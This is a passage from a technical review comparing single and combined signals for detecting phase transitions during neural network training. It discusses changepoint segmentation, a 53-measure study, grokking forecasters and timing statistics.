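A method that fits a constant to each segment doesn't do much better. Suppose the loss is standardised over 100 checkpoints between t = 0 and t = 5, with the common penalty of ln 100, or 4.6, for each boundary. If each fall were a clean drop, boundaries at the three transitions would reduce the squared error by about 96, 4.0 and 0.25, so only the first reduction would exceed the penalty. But the real curve is smooth, and an extra boundary on the upper shoulder of the first fall reduces the error nearly four times as much as one at the third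 transition. Any penalty low enough to find the third transition therefore also splits the first.

Evenly spaced boundaries are a surprisingly competitive baseline here. Five such boundaries fall at 0.83, 1.67, 2.50, 3.33 and 4.17. With a tolerance of 0.25, they recover the first and third transitions, although three of the five are false positives.

Taking the logarithm of the loss may make a second signal unnecessary. The log loss starts falling faster three separate times, once for each mode. A combined detector may therefore outperform the raw loss only because the researcher didn't try the log loss. This method works only if the loss can reach zero. With an irreducible loss of 1, as when the targets contain noise, the third transition isn't visible in the log loss either.

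When the loss is not enough to detect the third transition by itself, the second signal has to respond strongly there. Suppose the loss shifts by only 1 standard error, and the researcher adds the squared CUSUM statistics of the two signals and tests the sum at one candidate time with a 5% false-alarm rate. The second signal then has to shift by 2.94 standard errors for the test to detect the transition with probability 0.80. Tested alone, it would have to shift by only 2.80, so including the loss makes this transition slightly harder to detect.

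The combination can still outperform the best single signal over the whole run if each signal detects a transition that the other misses. For example, the loss can detect the first two transitions, and a probe for the third mode can detect the third. Pooling their boundaries recovers all three, though each signal needs a stricter threshold to limit the total number of false boundaries. Requiring both signals to mark the same boundary would usually recover none. If the second signal instead responds clearly to all three modes, as a count of the modes learned so far would, it is the best single signal and the loss adds little.

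Changing the starting value u₀ in the same network controls how much the transitions overlap. With u₀ = 0.01, the network has learned 10% of the third mode before it has learned half of the second. Lowering u₀ to 0.000001 moves the times at which the three modes are half learned to 1.90, 3.63 and 6.91 without lengthening the transitions, so they no longer overlap. If a detector fails at u₀ = 0.01 but succeeds at u₀ = 0.000001, it failed because the transitions overlapped, not because the changes were small.

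This model may be linked to grokking. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses a linear model to treat grokking as a delayed escape from a low-accuracy state, and predicts up to one stage for each feature the network can learn. It also predicts that the logarithm of the waiting time grows in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate. If that holds in ordinary networks, changing either setting would be an easy way to vary when the transitions happen, so that guessing the same time for every run no longer works.

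### Fifty-three signals, one at a time

*Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* (ICML 2026) is the broadest comparison of signals on known transitions. It covers 53 measures of the network's weights, internal activations and outputs, none of which require knowing how the network solves its task. According to the paper, researchers have mostly studied such measures in isolation, and the most reliable ways to detect training phases still depend on understanding the network's mechanism beforehand.

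The paper divides each measure's trajectory into phases by fitting a hidden Markov model with Gaussian states. Using the same kind of detector for every measure removes one common source of unfairness in the comparison. The training runs come from two tasks, modular addition and a new multilingual version of it. In the multilingual version, each language's share of the training data controls how much successive transitions overlap. Presumably the network learns a language with more data sooner, so unequal shares separate the transitions.

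Once the transitions overlapped, recovery got worse for all 53 measures. It got worse even when the hidden Markov model was fitted to validation accuracy, which measures the network's performance directly. The paper takes this as a hint that the hidden-state framework has limits. One plausible reason is that each hidden state has a fixed mean. If the network starts learning a second language before it has finished the first, accuracy passes through the level between them without stopping, so the model has no plateau to assign to a state.

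The measures that most consistently did relatively well were prediction entropy, the effective dimension found by principal component analysis, and the LLC. Prediction entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over many answers. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions along which a set of vectors varies. Both take far less compute than the LLC.

On this kind of task, a combined detector should have to beat the best of the 53 single measures, as chosen on tuning runs, rather than a weaker one such as a weight norm. The paper's abstract gives no recovery scores and mentions no test of combined measures, so it does not show whether combining them would help.

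The validation accuracy result can support either view. If the detector is at fault, adding signals may not help much, because each state would still need a plateau. But different signals could be most useful when transitions overlap. Accuracy measured separately for each language would show two clear rises where the average shows one long one, though this requires knowing about the languages beforehand, which a task-agnostic method is meant to avoid. The three best measures are a natural set to try together, since they describe quite different properties of the network and may not make all the same errors.

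A smaller version of this test would take little compute. *Developmental stages in multi problem grokking*, a student project, trained a toy transformer on modular addition and multiplication together, varying their ratio in the training data and estimating the LLC. In this setup, the accuracy on each operation would show when the known transitions happened.

### Combined and single signals compared

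Nobody appears to have published a test comparing a combined segmentation of training runs with the best single signal at the same rate of false boundaries. The voting studies on other time series compare algorithms on one curve, which is a different problem. *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) combines geometric, information-theoretic and linguistic measures to detect transitions during training, partly because earlier work often relied on isolated signals such as curvature. Showing that such signals change together would not be enough, because a test would need to count the transitions that the combination finds and the best single signal misses.

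The closest evidence comes from Howe's forecasts, which are meant to raise an alarm before an ability appears. Forecasting differs from segmentation because it uses only data from the run so far and counts an early alarm as a success. But Howe selected forecasters on training runs only, limited their false alarms to 5%, and scored some of them on new runs after fixing every setting.

Part of this work used 466 grokking runs. A forecaster that combined several features gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on new seeds, without false alarms in runs that had learned the wrong structure. Howe then tested it on runs where an intervention had held the weight norm at unusual values, and its warning time collapsed. The intervention changed the features that had prevented false alarms. A forecaster based on the norm alone also failed, with a median warning of zero. A single probe for the structure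 the network needs still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, so the combination was less robust than this probe in this test.

Howe's remedy was a forecaster that raises an alarm only when the probe responds and the weight norm is within a range where, according to earlier experiments, the network can generalise. It gave 12,400 steps of warning on the altered runs and missed none of them. The paper doesn't show that both conditions are necessary. The warning time is within the range achieved by the probe alone, and the paper reports neither a result for the norm condition alone nor a false-alarm rate for the two combined.

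The combined detector succeeded more clearly in the language where attending to the previous token is useful in itself. The previous-token head alone gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction could not form. Howe combined it with a graded measure of copying and raised an alarm only when both passed their thresholds at the same evaluation. The combination gave no false alarms in the same ten runs, and a median warning of 1,900 steps in the ten runs where copying emerged. The early rise of the induction score, a single signal, also gave no false alarms but only 550 steps of warning.

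The combined forecaster has a real advantage over a single signal with the same false-alarm record, though the test is small. The copying measure was not enough by itself, because it gave brief false alarms in two of the ten runs where copying later emerged. The combined forecaster has almost no advantage in dating the transition. Its alarms put the ten runs in exactly the order in which copying later emerged, and the induction score had only one neighbouring pair the wrong way round.

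This combination worked because Howe knew how the two signals were related. A simple majority vote can be badly wrong when most of the signals track something other than the change being detected. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, eight of the eleven signals looked better in the declining runs than in the healthy ones at every checkpoint after the onset, so a majority vote on whether training was going well would have been wrong.

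For grokking, Mehendale and Chopra's measurements allow a rough estimate of how much more precise a combined date could be. In the 29 transformers that grokked, they compared several measures with the step at which test accuracy reached 95%. Two of these measures use the fact that the network solves the task with a few frequencies:

| Event | Steps after 95% test accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
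|---|---|
| Loss using only those frequencies is halfway down | −1,966 ± 647 |
| Effective rank starts its main fall | −1,888 ± 992 |
| Loss without those frequencies is halfway up | −1,026 ± 646 |
| Effective rank falls fastest | 905 ± 506 |

The average dates span almost 2,900 steps, although they all belong to the same transition. A vote with a tolerance of 1,000 steps would split them into at least two groups unless the researcher first subtracted each measure's usual lag. After that correction, the most accurate single date is that of the fastest fall in effective rank, with an error of 506 steps. If the errors were independent, a weighted average of that date and the dates from the two losses would have an error of about 340 steps. With a correlation of 0.6 between every pair, the error would be about 490 steps, hardly better than the single date. The errors must be somewhat correlated,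 because any error in the 95% date affects all three lags equally. Computing the two losses also requires knowing which frequencies the network uses.
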